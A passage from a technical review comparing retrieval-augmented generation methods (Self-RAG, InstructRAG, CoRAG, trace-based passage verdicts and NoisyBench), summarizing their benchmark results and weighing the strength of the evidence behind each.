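The generator learned its tokens from the critic, which learned them from GPT-4, so errors can enter at each stage. Asai and colleagues checked GPT-4's labels themselves on 20 random examples per group, and compared the critic's labels with GPT-4's on held-out examples.

| Token group | Authors' agreement with GPT-4 | Critic's agreement with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | 95% | 93.8% |
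| IsSup | 90% | 93.5% |
| IsRel | 95% | 80.2% |
| IsUse | 80% | 73.5% |

The first column is weak evidence because 95% agreement means 19 examples out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to nearly 100%.

According to the paper's main text, the critic agrees with GPT-4 over 90% of the time on most token groups, but the paper's table shows this for only two of the four. The lower figure for relevance is more worrying than the one for usefulness, because the relevance token is supposed to separate useful passages from noisy ones. The critic disagreed with GPT-4 on about one relevance label in five, and the generator was trained on the critic's labels. A smaller model, FLAN-3B, did slightly better on relevance (82.0%) but much worse on support (73.1%). Errors on usefulness do less damage because they were often confusions between grades 4 and 5, which differ by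 only 0.25 points of score at the default weight.

These figures describe the critic, but the program ranks by the tokens the generator writes. The direct evidence on the generator's tokens is a small human evaluation of 50 sampled outputs, from PopQA and from a task of writing short biographies. Annotators found the relevance and support tokens "mostly aligned" with their own assessments. They also rated whether the answers were plausible and supported by the cited passage. Those ratings excluded outputs that Self-RAG had labelled irrelevant or unsupported, so they don't measure the quality of its answers overall.

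### Results in 2023

Asai and colleagues tested Self-RAG on six tasks: PopQA, TriviaQA, PubHealth, ASQA, the biographies and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science exam questions. All the models in this table received retrieved passages at test time. The PopQA and TriviaQA scores are substring accuracy.

| Model | PopQA | TriviaQA | PubHealth | ARC-Challenge | Biographies | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citation precision |
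|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, fine-tuned | 48.7 | 57.3 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 78.2 | 31.0 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca 13B | 46.1 | 66.9 | 51.1 | 57.6 | 77.7 | 34.8 | 2.0 |
| ChatGPT | 50.8 | 65.7 | 54.7 | 75.3 | – | 40.7 | 65.1 |
| Self-RAG 7B | 54.9 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.3 | 81.2 | 30.0 | 66.9 |
| Self-RAG 13B | 55.8 | 69.3 | 74.5 | 73.1 | 80.2 | 31.7 | 70.3 |

These were strong results for open models of that size in 2023. The 13B model beat ChatGPT on PopQA, TriviaQA and PubHealth when both used the same kind of retrieval, partly because retrieval lowered ChatGPT's scores on TriviaQA and PubHealth. Without passages, ChatGPT scored 74.3 on TriviaQA, above either version of Self-RAG, and 70.1 on PubHealth.

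On ASQA, Self-RAG had the best citation scores among open models but not the best correctness, although Asai and colleagues write that it did best among open models on all tasks. Alpaca 13B (a version of Llama-2 trained to follow instructions) scored 34.8 for correctness against Self-RAG's 31.7. The fine-tuned Llama-2 7B also scored a point higher than Self-RAG at the same size.

The fine-tuned Llama-2 is the most informative comparison because it trained on the same prompts and responses as Self-RAG. Self-RAG 7B beat it by 6.2 points on PopQA, 9.1 on TriviaQA and 8.1 on PubHealth, but by only 1.5 on ARC-Challenge. Asai and colleagues reasonably conclude that the gains don't come solely from the training data. But the baseline saw no passages during training, unlike the models in Yoran and colleagues' answer-only training. Self-RAG trained with both passages and tokens, and chose among several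 candidates at answer time, so any of these could account for the difference. In the ablations, removing either the passages or the critic's tokens from training lowered scores substantially.

The largest gap by far is in citation precision, which measures whether the cited passages support the claims. Self-RAG scored 66.9 and the fine-tuned Llama-2 scored 5.0. Self-RAG writes each sentence from one passage, so the source to cite is known, and its ranking favors supported sentences. The fine-tuned Llama-2 was given several passages at once and told to put bracketed numbers after its claims, which it had not been trained to do with passages. Its low score probably reflects trouble with the citation task as much as poor judgment of evidence. ChatGPT scored 65.1 with the same kind of instruction and no reflection tokens.

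### Self-RAG as a baseline in 2026

Three years on, Self-RAG is taught in textbooks and used as a standard baseline. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents Self-RAG's four tokens as one of the main designs for retrieval systems. Papers that compare new methods with Self-RAG often use its original Llama-2 7B model, so they compare a 2023 base model with newer ones.

Self-RAG performs fairly well in *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (Alam, Surdeanu and Riloff, 2026), where the task is to fill in a missing fact about an obscure subject, such as where a certain architect studied. On MALT, a test set of such facts, Self-RAG scored 54.2% exact match. RECOMP, which compresses the passages before the model reads them, scored 37.1%, and the paper's own method scored 58.6% on Llama-2 7B chat. That method needs no fine-tuning of the answering model, but it uses GPT-4o-mini to summarize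 the passages first, so some of its 4.4-point lead over Self-RAG may come from using a stronger model.

*LODESTAR* (Hsu, Ko and colleagues, 2026) offers a more revealing test, which separates choosing a passage from writing the answer. An unmodified Llama-3.1-8B answered 5,008 questions from five sets, using one of ten retrieved passages for each question. Only the method of picking that passage varied. One method used Self-RAG's released critic. Another used entropy, a measure of the answering model's uncertainty. The model answered from each passage in turn, and the program kept the answer whose first token the model was most certain of. The paper's own method, also called LODESTAR, adds a fixed warning to the prompt that the passage may be about a similar subject instead of the one in the question. GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the correct one in meaning.

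| Passage given to Llama-3.1-8B | Exact match | Correct according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.5% | 39.2% |
| Top search result | 36.0% | 57.5% |
| Chosen by Self-RAG's critic | 38.3% | 62.1% |
| Chosen by lowest entropy | 40.4% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by LODESTAR | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Best of the ten in hindsight | 58.8% | 83.1% |

The critic's choices beat the top search result on both measures. Llama-3.1-8B had no training on reflection tokens and didn't write any, so the gain comes only from selection. This is good evidence that the judgments contain useful information about passages. But selecting by the answering model's own certainty, which requires no trained judge, did about as well. It scored 2.1 points higher on exact match and 0.8 points lower according to GPT-4o. Both methods were far from the best possible choice.

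Hsu and colleagues also ran the complete Self-RAG model, and its results depended heavily on the scoring. Its exact match averaged 19.7%, less than half of LODESTAR's. It scored 39.9% on Natural Questions, higher than LODESTAR, but 8.0% on SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs. Natural Questions is part of Self-RAG's training data, so the model had learned the short answers that this set expects. On the other sets it tended to answer in full sentences, which exact match counts as wrong. Its answers averaged 11.9 words, against 4.2 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o accepted 59.8% of its answers, 4.6 points fewer than for LODESTAR. The two methods were statistically tied on substring accuracy, the measure that Asai and colleagues had used. That measure favors long answers, and the base models differ, so neither the tie nor the gap in exact match gives a clean comparison of the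 methods.

A checking step may add little to a system that already searches well. Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested hundreds of combinations of retrieval components, with GPT-5.1 writing the answers. They group Self-RAG with other methods that add correction loops around the answering model. Adding a loop of this general kind to a strong retrieval system hardly improved how well the answers were grounded in the passages, and it lowered retrieval quality and slowed responses. This result bears on Self-RAG only indirectly, because GPT-5.1 is far more capable than Llama-2 7B and had no training on reflection tokens.

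## InstructRAG: rationales written from the known answer

Chain-of-Note and Self-RAG both depended on GPT-4 for their training judgments. In 2024 Wei and colleagues at the University of Virginia designed InstructRAG to work without a stronger model as a teacher. It uses the correct answers that question-answering training sets already contain. A model that is shown the answer should be able to explain fairly easily which passages support it, and the same model can then learn to write such explanations without seeing the answer.

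### How the method works

In the first step, a writer model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct by default) receives a training question, the retrieved passages and the correct answer. It is prompted to identify the useful passages and explain how their contents lead to that answer. If no passage agrees with the answer, the writer has to explain the answer from its own knowledge without referring to the passages.

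For the bridge question, the prompt would contain the three passages and the answer "1964", and the writer should explain that the date comes from passage 1. If the search had returned only passages 2 and 3, the writer should set both aside and explain from memory why the answer is 1964.

In the second step, the model learns from these rationales. With *q* for the question, *D* for the passages and *r* for the rationale, the fine-tuned version of InstructRAG maximizes

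log p(r | q, D)

averaged over the training set. The rationale normally ends with the answer, so the formula has no separate term for it. The correct answer was in the writer's input, but it isn't in the learner's. Given only the question and the three passages, the learner has to make the whole rationale probable, including the final "1964".

This objective gives every token the same weight, without the extra training on the answer alone that Yu and colleagues used for Chain-of-Note.

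InstructRAG also has a version without fine-tuning, where the prompt starts with two example questions and their rationales. The examples leave out their passages to save memory, so a rationale can mention a document that isn't in the prompt.

### The case for rationales and the consistency check

Wei and colleagues argue that their method needs no supervision beyond the usual questions and answers. This is true of the default setup, although using a 70-billion-parameter model to write the rationales produced somewhat better training data. They also argue that a model trained only on answers has to work out how to deal with noise, while a rationale shows it how. Finally, a user can check a rationale against the passages, which is impossible with a bare answer.

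Wei and colleagues checked whether each rationale contained the correct answer as a substring. On training questions where at least one passage contained the answer, 98% of the rationales did, averaged over five question sets.

That figure shows that the writer nearly always reached the given answer, as instructed. It is weak evidence that the reasoning was sound, because the writer only had to repeat the answer from the prompt. For example, a rationale that called the cheddar passage useful would still pass if it concluded "1964".

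Wei and colleagues print a rationale with this kind of fault. The question is where Catherine Tishem was born, and the correct answer is Norwich. The rationale says that one document implies she was not born in Norwich and another implies she was born in Antwerp, then concludes, "Based on the above information, the answer is Norwich." A substring match would accept this. Wei and colleagues use it to show what a language model acting as judge can catch, and the judge did detect the contradiction. A user who read the rationale would notice it too, which supports the argument about checking, but would not know which city to believe.

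Over all training questions, including those where no passage contained the answer, 89% of the rationales passed. The search found the answer for about two thirds of questions on average. If that also holds for the training questions, only around 70% of rationales passed where the search failed. Wei and colleagues left filtering for future work, so the failed rationales presumably stayed in the training data. Some may have been correct in different words, but the model probably learned from a fair number of bad examples and still improved.

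### Results with Llama-3 8B

The five question sets include 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The scores are substring accuracy, except on ASQA, which has its own string-matching score. Every row uses Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
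| Passages, no training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Passages, two examples with answers | 63.1 | 74.2 | 60.1 | 45.3 | 42.6 |
| Passages, two examples with rationales | 64.2 | 76.8 | 62.1 | 50.4 | 44.7 |
| Answer-only training | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
| Training on rationales | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

Training on rationales beat answer-only training on every dataset, by 1.1 to 9.1 points. The two trained models had identical prompts at test time, so this is a cleaner comparison than the one in Chain-of-Note. The abstract reports an average improvement of 8.3% over the best baseline, a relative figure that matches the average gain of 4.8 points over answer-only training.

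But on PopQA, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, an untrained model with two example answers in its prompt scored higher than the model trained only on answers. Rationale training's average lead shrinks to 3.6 points when measured against the best result without rationales on each dataset.

Oddly, fine-tuning on thousands of correct answers does worse than two examples. Part of the reason may be that substring accuracy favors longer outputs, as Wei and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. When GPT-4o judged the Natural Questions answers instead, the gap between the two trained models roughly halved.

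On 2WikiMultiHopQA, answer-only training raised the score by 12.7 points over the untrained model with passages, and training with rationales added just 1.1 more. The retrieved passages contained the answer for 40.7% of these questions, the lowest share of the five datasets, so there was often no useful passage to cite in a rationale.

Wei and colleagues also retrained Self-RAG on Llama-3 8B, and it scored below answer-only training on all five sets. The comparison was uneven, since they trained a separate InstructRAG model on each set's own questions but trained Self-RAG on its released training data. They used the released data because labeling the new sets would have required GPT-4.

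### More passages and unfamiliar tasks

Retrieving more passages makes it more likely that one contains the answer, but also increases the share that are noisy. As Wei and colleagues increased the number of passages, the baselines' accuracy leveled off or fell, while both versions of InstructRAG continued to improve. This is good evidence that InstructRAG makes better use of a long list of search results, but weaker evidence that it is robust to noise, because useful passages increased along with noisy ones. Yu and colleagues' test, which fixed the proportion of noise, better separates robustness to noise from the ability to use more passages.

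InstructRAG also transferred to question sets it hadn't trained on. Wei and colleagues moved it from PopQA's short answers to ASQA's long ones, from ASQA to PopQA, and from PopQA to 2WikiMultiHopQA, and it beat the corresponding baselines each time. Unexpectedly, the version without fine-tuning did much better on PopQA with example rationales from ASQA than with examples from PopQA itself. Wei and colleagues suggest that ASQA's long answers, which cover several readings of an ambiguous question, work as demonstrations of reasoning. Longer outputs may also have raised the substring score.

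Wei and colleagues then tested the model trained on PopQA on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. With retrieved material, it solved 64.6% of them at the first attempt, compared with 59.8% for the original Llama-3. Without retrieval, it solved 60.4%, compared with 58.5%. The gain without retrieval can't come from judging passages, since there were none. They observed that the trained model wrote more comments explaining its code, so a general habit of explanation seems to have transferred as well. They didn't test a model trained only on answers on this task.

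### The objection from writing with the answer in view

A rationale written this way justifies an answer the writer was given. If the training set had wrongly given 1890, the writer would probably have called the railway passage useful and explained how it leads to 1890. Even when the given answer is right, the writer can take a shortcut by looking for the passage that contains "1964". The learner isn't given the date, so it has to recognize that passage 2 is about a different bridge, and rationales based on the shortcut may not teach it to do that.

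Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, develop this objection for reasoning in general. The writer sees the answer and draws its reasoning from P(R | Q, A), but the trained model has to reason without the answer, from P(R | Q). They argue that the trained model picks up a confident, direct style that works only when the answer is already known.

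They measure the writer's dependence on the answer by how much seeing the answer reduces uncertainty about each next token. Telling the writer not to reveal the answer raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on their normalized scale, even though slightly fewer of the answer's words appeared in the text. They attribute this to the model having to keep track of the answer in order to avoid mentioning it.

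The evidence that training on reasoning written with the answer in view harms accuracy is mixed. After such training, Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, fell from 70.0 to 33.3. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the drop to a lack of comparable mathematics in the training data, and their AIME comparison includes no model trained on reasoning written without the answer. On ArenaHard, a set of open-ended requests, the difference was small: training on reasoning written with the answer in view scored 44.0, against 45.2 without. Their own method, in which the writer sees the answer throughout but outlines the steps in abstract terms before filling them in, scored 48.2, so seeing the answer doesn't have to make the reasoning worse as training data.

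In InstructRAG's defense, the learner's prompt does not include the known answer during training, and at test time the model must also write its rationale without knowing the answer. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) did the opposite, putting the correct answer in the learner's prompt during training to produce a model that reasons backward from a fixed conclusion.

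There is also a positive argument for showing the writer the answer. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RAVR*, define the usefulness *s(z)* of a piece of reasoning *z* as the probability that the model gives the correct answer *y*\* after writing it. If *μ* is the average usefulness of reasoning written without the answer, Bayes' rule gives

p(z | x, y\*) = p(z | x) · s(z) / μ

Seeing the answer therefore makes reasoning of above-average usefulness more likely and below-average reasoning less likely, which raises the average usefulness from *μ* to *μ* + Var(s)/*μ*.

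Suppose a model that can't see the answer is equally likely to write a rationale that picks the road bridge passage, with a usefulness of 0.9, or one that picks the railway passage, with a usefulness of 0.1. The average is 0.5. Once the model sees "1964", the first rationale has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and average usefulness rises to 0.82. (The numbers are invented.)

The proof assumes that a model with the answer in its prompt follows Bayes' rule, which real models do only approximately. It also defines usefulness by the answer alone, so a rationale that just asserts "1964" has a usefulness close to 1. The proof therefore doesn't resolve the complaint about shortcuts.

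Lin and colleagues showed Qwen3-1.7B the answers to 50 hard questions that it had failed in eight attempts. For over half of them, it then wrote reasoning that a GPT-5 judge found coherent and free of signs that the model had seen the answer. Their training method penalizes reasoning that the model would be unlikely to produce without the answer, whereas InstructRAG has no such penalty.

In InstructRAG, hiding the answer from the model that writes the rationales slightly lowered the trained model's scores. This is the best evidence, for questions with retrieved passages, on whether seeing the answer makes the rationales worse for training. If it did serious damage, hiding the answer should have raised the scores. The damage may be limited because the passages often contain the answer, so the trained model can infer most of what the rationale writer was given.

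The objection is stronger when the search fails. If no passage gives the date and the writer doesn't remember it, the prompt still requires the writer to explain "1964" from its own knowledge. The learner then trains on a confident account of a fact that perhaps neither model knew. Chain-of-Note's examples included "unknown" as a possible answer, but InstructRAG's prompt doesn't offer that option, so this training could encourage a model to make things up.

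### Later methods

Researchers have since used InstructRAG as both a component and a baseline. *AlignRAG*, by a different group (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), adds a second model that criticizes the written reasoning. This critic learned to point out where reasoning departs from the passages by training on pairs of responses, one from a capable model and one from a much weaker one. The answering model then revises what it wrote.

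*AlignRAG* also repeats the InstructRAG comparison on other models. Across the same five question sets, InstructRAG averaged 60.4 on Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 57.7 for the same model only prompted to reason over the passages. On two Qwen2.5 models, the gains were 3.3 and 2.5 points. The prompted models also wrote out their reasoning, so longer output is a less likely explanation for these gains than it is in the comparison with answer-only training.

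Adding the critic to InstructRAG improved the average on these sets by 0.8 to 2.0 points. On two sets that neither the critic nor InstructRAG had trained on, the gain evidently depended on the model, with Qwen2.5-14B rising from 24.9 to 33.4 but Llama-3.1-8B only from 28.4 to 29.4.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), who include two of InstructRAG's three authors, object in *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* that InstructRAG needs task-specific knowledge and costly fine-tuning. Their system, WinnowRAG, sorts many passages into groups by topic and assigns each group to a separate copy of a language model. Each copy writes its evidence, a rationale and an answer, and a critic model decides which copies are wrong. The rationales serve as input to the critic at answer time, and no model is trained on them.

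*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (Song, Long and Chang, 2026) presents CoRAG, which trains a reranker and an answering model together without rationales. Both models are rewarded when the output contains the correct answer. The answering model is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as in InstructRAG.

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
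|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructRAG, fine-tuned | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |
| CoRAG | 71.2 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 58.2 | 45.8 |

CoRAG scored higher on four of the five sets, although it was trained on only about 10,000 PopQA questions. It did worse on ASQA, which Song and colleagues attribute to the difference between ASQA's ambiguous questions and PopQA's single-fact ones. A system can therefore outscore InstructRAG without learning from rationales, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of leaving them out. CoRAG's reranker changes which passages the model reads, while the InstructRAG scores come from the original paper, where the model read the search results without reranking. CoRAG's reward is also the substring test used to measure accuracy on four of the sets, so training could have raised the score by making the model name more candidate answers.

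## Passage verdicts that are labelled or rewarded directly

Chain-of-Note and InstructRAG train a model to imitate written judgments, with little checking of whether those judgments are right. Other methods check the judgment directly, either by comparing the model's verdict on each passage with a label or by rewarding the model for writing down the right evidence.

### A trace with labels at each stage

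Mishra and colleagues train a model to assess its passages in a fixed format, which they call a think trace, and then respond. There are three stages:

1. The model gives each passage a verdict of "supports", "partially supports" or "irrelevant". It adds a one-sentence key fact and a rating of the source's quality based on its web address.
2. It compares the passages and chooses one of five descriptions: no conflict, complementary information, conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
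3. It writes an answer with citations, or a fixed phrase of refusal.

The middle verdict is deliberately broad because a model that can only choose "useful" or "useless" tends to refuse whenever no single passage answers the question.

Stage 2 handles conflicts between passages, which Self-RAG can't do because its generator reads one passage at a time. Suppose the search on the Forth Road Bridge also returns a fourth passage, which wrongly dates the opening to 1974. Under the longest prompt, the model must judge only what is in the passage and ignore its own knowledge, so the 1964 and 1974 passages should both get "supports". The model should then describe the set as misinformation, answer 1964 and correct the other date. But no stage includes a method for working out which date is true. The model can use the source ratings and perhaps its memory, though the prompt forbids the latter. It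 also gets little practice, because only 20 of the 943 training and validation examples involve misinformation.

A panel of language models voted on the labels. Human reviewers' majority verdict matched the panel's on 92 of 100 passages, though the reviewers could see the panel's verdict as they worked. The conflict labels are less reliable. Two people reviewed each of the 943 examples, and at least one of them changed the label on 171, but the released labels do not include these changes.

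Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the open models Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on 862 of these examples. They tested the models on 736 new examples, 128 of which had too little evidence for an answer. Unlike in Chain-of-Note, a model should refuse to answer these 128 even if it remembers the answer.

### Better refusals without more correct answers

The main score is Refusal F1. If *P* is the share of a model's refusals that were required and *R* is the share of the 128 unanswerable examples it refused, then

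F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that answers everything scores zero, although it makes the right decision on 82.6% of the examples.

Mishra and colleagues tried prompts of 1,965, 195 and 40 words. No tuned model scored below 0.826 with any of them. The best untuned score was 0.429, from Qwen2.5-7B with the longest prompt. It refused 63% of the unanswerable examples, but also 30% of the answerable questions with passages from the web. With the 40-word prompt, no untuned model scored above 0.031, while the tuned models did about as well as with the longer prompts.

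Prompting for a different kind of writing helped only sometimes. Models given worked examples of step-by-step reasoning refused between 32 and 85 of the 128 examples. Models prompted in the Chain-of-Note style refused none, perhaps because the original instructions don't mention refusing.

The high scores after tuning may partly reflect how the test was built. All 128 unanswerable examples come from Trust-Align, an earlier resource on refusals, and so do some of the training examples. The questions don't overlap, but a tuned model could have learned to recognize the style of that source. Some results suggest that the models also respond to the evidence itself. When they wrongly refused an answerable question, the panel had marked only 12–20% of its passages as supporting, on average, compared with 41–43% for the questions they answered.

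Training on the trace raised single-truth recall in only 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. This metric is the share of questions on which the response gives the correct answer as its conclusion, whereas substring accuracy also credits a passing mention. With the 40-word prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's recall fell from 0.757 to 0.686, perhaps partly because wrongly refused questions count as zero.

With the 40-word prompt, tuning raised factual grounding, the share of claims that a cited passage supports, from at most 0.108 to at least 0.792. This gain may partly reflect learning to cite, because the prompt doesn't describe the citation format and a claim without a citation counts as ungrounded. With the 195-word prompt, which covers citations, untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.897 and the tuned version 0.849.

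### The comparison with answer-only training

To measure what the trace contributes, Mishra and colleagues also trained two of the models on the same 862 examples with the trace removed, leaving only the final answer or refusal. Comparing tuned with untuned models can't isolate the trace's effect, because tuning also teaches the refusal rule and the answer format. This table gives the results with the 40-word prompt.

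| Score | Llama-3.1-8B, answer-only | Llama-3.1-8B, trace | Qwen2.5-7B, answer-only | Qwen2.5-7B, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of refusals that were required | 0.696 | 0.882 | 0.669 | 0.865 |
| Share of unanswerable examples refused | 0.930 | 0.992 | 0.836 | 0.898 |
| Refusal F1 | 0.796 | 0.934 | 0.743 | 0.881 |
| Correct decisions to answer or refuse | 0.917 | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.958 |
| Factual grounding | 0.718 | 0.857 | 0.683 | 0.837 |
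| Single-truth recall | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.613 | 0.686 |

The trace-trained models did better on every measure, including a rating of how well the response suited the type of conflict. But answer-only training alone produced most of the improvement in refusals. Untuned Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.015 on Refusal F1 with this prompt. Answer-only training raised that to 0.796, about 85% of the way to the trace-trained model's 0.934. The proportion for Qwen2.5-7B is almost the same.

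Training with the trace mainly prevented needless refusals. Converted to counts, the results show that answer-only Llama wrongly refused 52 of the 608 answerable questions, while trace-trained Llama refused 17. For Qwen2.5-7B, the number fell from 53 to 18. Each trace-trained model also refused 8 more of the unanswerable examples. The drop in needless refusals accounts for part of the gains elsewhere in the table, because each such refusal scores zero for grounding. If each model grounded its 35 recovered answers as well as its others, this drop alone explains about 0.05 of the 0.14 to 0.15 difference in grounding.

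The two kinds of training also differed in more than the trace. The trace-trained models saw 27 or 48 extra questions, all answerable, which might have made them less likely to refuse. They also trained on separate exercises in which they wrote only the passage verdicts or only the type of conflict. Mishra and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the trace. That is plausible because there were so few extra questions, but the exercises make it harder to tell which part of the supervision mattered.

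A better control would train a model on the same verdicts, conflict labels and answers without teaching it to write them as a trace before the answer. Mishra and colleagues plan this experiment but haven't run it. The current comparison shows that supervision on verdicts and conflicts is worth adding to supervision on answers, but not whether the model has to write the verdicts when it answers. Writing the trace makes outputs much longer. Llama's averaged 2,425 characters after training on traces, against 241 after training on answers alone.

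### Giving the model correct notes

In another experiment, Mishra and colleagues tested the stages separately by adding correct passage notes, the correct conflict label, or both to the trained models' input. The notes consisted of the panel's verdict and key fact for each passage. The table gives the average change in score.

| Score | Correct notes | Correct conflict label | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
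| Factual grounding | +0.047 | −0.006 | +0.046 |
| Share of cited passages that support the claim | +0.033 | −0.005 | +0.034 |
| Response suits the type of conflict | +0.008 | +0.013 | +0.011 |
| Correct decisions to answer or refuse | −0.002 | −0.003 | −0.004 |

Correct notes improved grounding in all 12 combinations of model and prompt, which is evidence that notes in the input can influence what the model writes and cites. However, the scorer accepts a passage as support only if the panel labelled it "supports" or "partially supports", and the correct notes contain those labels. Some of the gain therefore came from showing the models which passages the scorer would accept.

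The decision to answer or refuse hardly changed, even though the trained models' own verdicts agreed with the panel's on only about 74–87% of passages. The models' decisions may depend more on the passages as a whole than on the individual verdicts. There was also little room to improve, because 93–98% of the decisions were already correct. The experiment supplied the correct notes in the prompt, so it didn't test the effect of editing verdicts the model had written itself.

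Untuned models mostly did worse with the extra information. Giving them the correct conflict label lowered their grounding by 0.238, so even an accurate judgment can be unhelpful to a model that hasn't been trained to use it.

### Distraction in reasoning models

Lee and colleagues study distraction across a wider range of tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing test sets, three of which involve retrieval. The others cover reasoning, tool use and alignment, including social bias. Each question appears in four settings: with no distractor, with random documents, with random chat history, and with hard distractors that resemble the question. Each setting has 2,766 examples.

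Hard distractors hurt some models much more than others, so a high score on clean input is a poor guide to noise robustness. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-hop questions, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 without distractors, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with hard distractors. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 85.0 without distractors and 64.3 with hard distractors.

The drop of up to 80% in the paper's abstract needs some context, because the averages are harmonic means. For *n* scores *x*ᵢ, the harmonic mean is

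H = n / Σᵢ(1/xᵢ)

and one very low score can pull it down a long way. The 80% drop is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3. Its score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2 to 0.8, and that accounts for much of the change. An ordinary average of the same eleven scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of about 45%. That is still a severe loss, but it is much less dramatic.

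To see how accuracy varied with the length of reasoning, Lee and colleagues generated five answers to each question, sorted them by length and compared the length groups. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with higher accuracy on some datasets, including MuSiQue, and lower accuracy on others. With hard distractors, it went with lower accuracy on every dataset they tested. Differences in question difficulty can't explain this result, because the comparison is between answers to the same question. But the result doesn't show that the extra reasoning caused the errors, since whatever led the model to a wrong answer may also have made it write more.

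In either case, how the model uses the additional text matters for written judgments. A model can write three paragraphs about whether the railway bridge might be the right one without judging its passages any better.

### Rewarding the model for finding the useful information

Lee and colleagues then tried to make three reasoning models more robust. They built a training set of questions with distractors and, for many questions, a hint containing useful background. They compared four remedies:

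- a prompt designed to help models find information in long inputs
- supervised fine-tuning, with the answer and the useful reference as the target text
- reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, which depends on the answer and its format
- the same reinforcement learning with an additional reward for the reference, called the Rationale-Aware Reward

For the additional reward, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful information into a marked part of its output. A judge model compares this text with the known reference, and a match earns the reward. The aim is to distinguish cases that receive the same outcome reward. A model might answer "1964" because it found the right passage or because it remembered the date. It might answer "1890" because the railway passage misled it or because it had no idea.

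The next table gives the results with hard distractors. The rows for all eleven sets use the paper's harmonic means, while the rows for the three retrieval sets are ordinary averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Model and test sets | Untrained | Prompt | Supervised | Outcome reward | Outcome and reference rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, all eleven | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
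| Qwen3-4B, retrieval | 26.5 | 27.7 | 18.4 | 27.4 | 29.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, all eleven | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, retrieval | 18.4 | 17.1 | 16.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, all eleven | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, retrieval | 48.3 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 51.4 | 53.2 |

The reference reward added about 2 points to each model's overall average, a consistent but small gain. The versions with and without this reward are otherwise the same, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether it helps. For Qwen3-4B, the outcome reward had already added 6.9 points, so most of the improvement didn't require rewarding the evidence.

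On questions with retrieved passages, the effect is less consistent. The reference reward helped both Qwen models by about 2 points, but the DeepSeek model did worse with it on all three retrieval sets. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the special prompt alone did nearly as well as the best training. Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to provide robustness. The overall averages support this conclusion better than Qwen3-30B-A3B's retrieval scores do, because the prompt added less than a point to the Qwen models' averages.

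With random documents, Qwen3-4B's harmonic mean was 38.1 with the outcome reward alone and about 44.7 with the reference reward added. Most of that gain comes from one set of logic problems, on which the score rose from 15.9 to 33.4.

It is also unclear which version of Qwen3-4B was trained. The appendix names the "Thinking" version, but that version averages 32.7 without training in the main benchmark results, compared with 24.6 here. The untrained 30B model instead scores lower in the benchmark results, at 35.0 compared with 41.6 here, so the two sets of results may have used different versions or settings. The comparisons between training methods are therefore more reliable than the comparison with the untrained model.

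### Why supervised training worked in one study and failed in the other

Both studies used supervised fine-tuning with written evidence in the target text. Mishra and colleagues got large gains, while Lee and colleagues found that it made both Qwen models much worse. No experiment has settled why the results differ, but the studies vary in several ways that could matter.

Lee and colleagues trained reasoning models, which had already learned to work through a problem at length. Their description of the target text mentions the answer and the reference but no worked reasoning. If the targets contained none, every example taught the model to skip the reasoning it relied on. Lee and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, where new training overwrites existing abilities. Scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition are consistent with this. With random documents in the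 input, Qwen3-30B-A3B fell from 60.1 to 38.4 after supervised training. A reduced ability to recognise irrelevant documents could hardly explain the whole drop.

Mishra and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-following models, which had less of this kind of ability to lose. They also froze the original weights and trained a small set of additional ones, which probably limited forgetting.

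The training data differed as well. Mishra and colleagues trained on examples that closely resembled their test, including some from the pool of candidates they had collected for it. Lee and colleagues trained on a broad mixture of mathematics, code, science and conversation, then tested on data from other sources.

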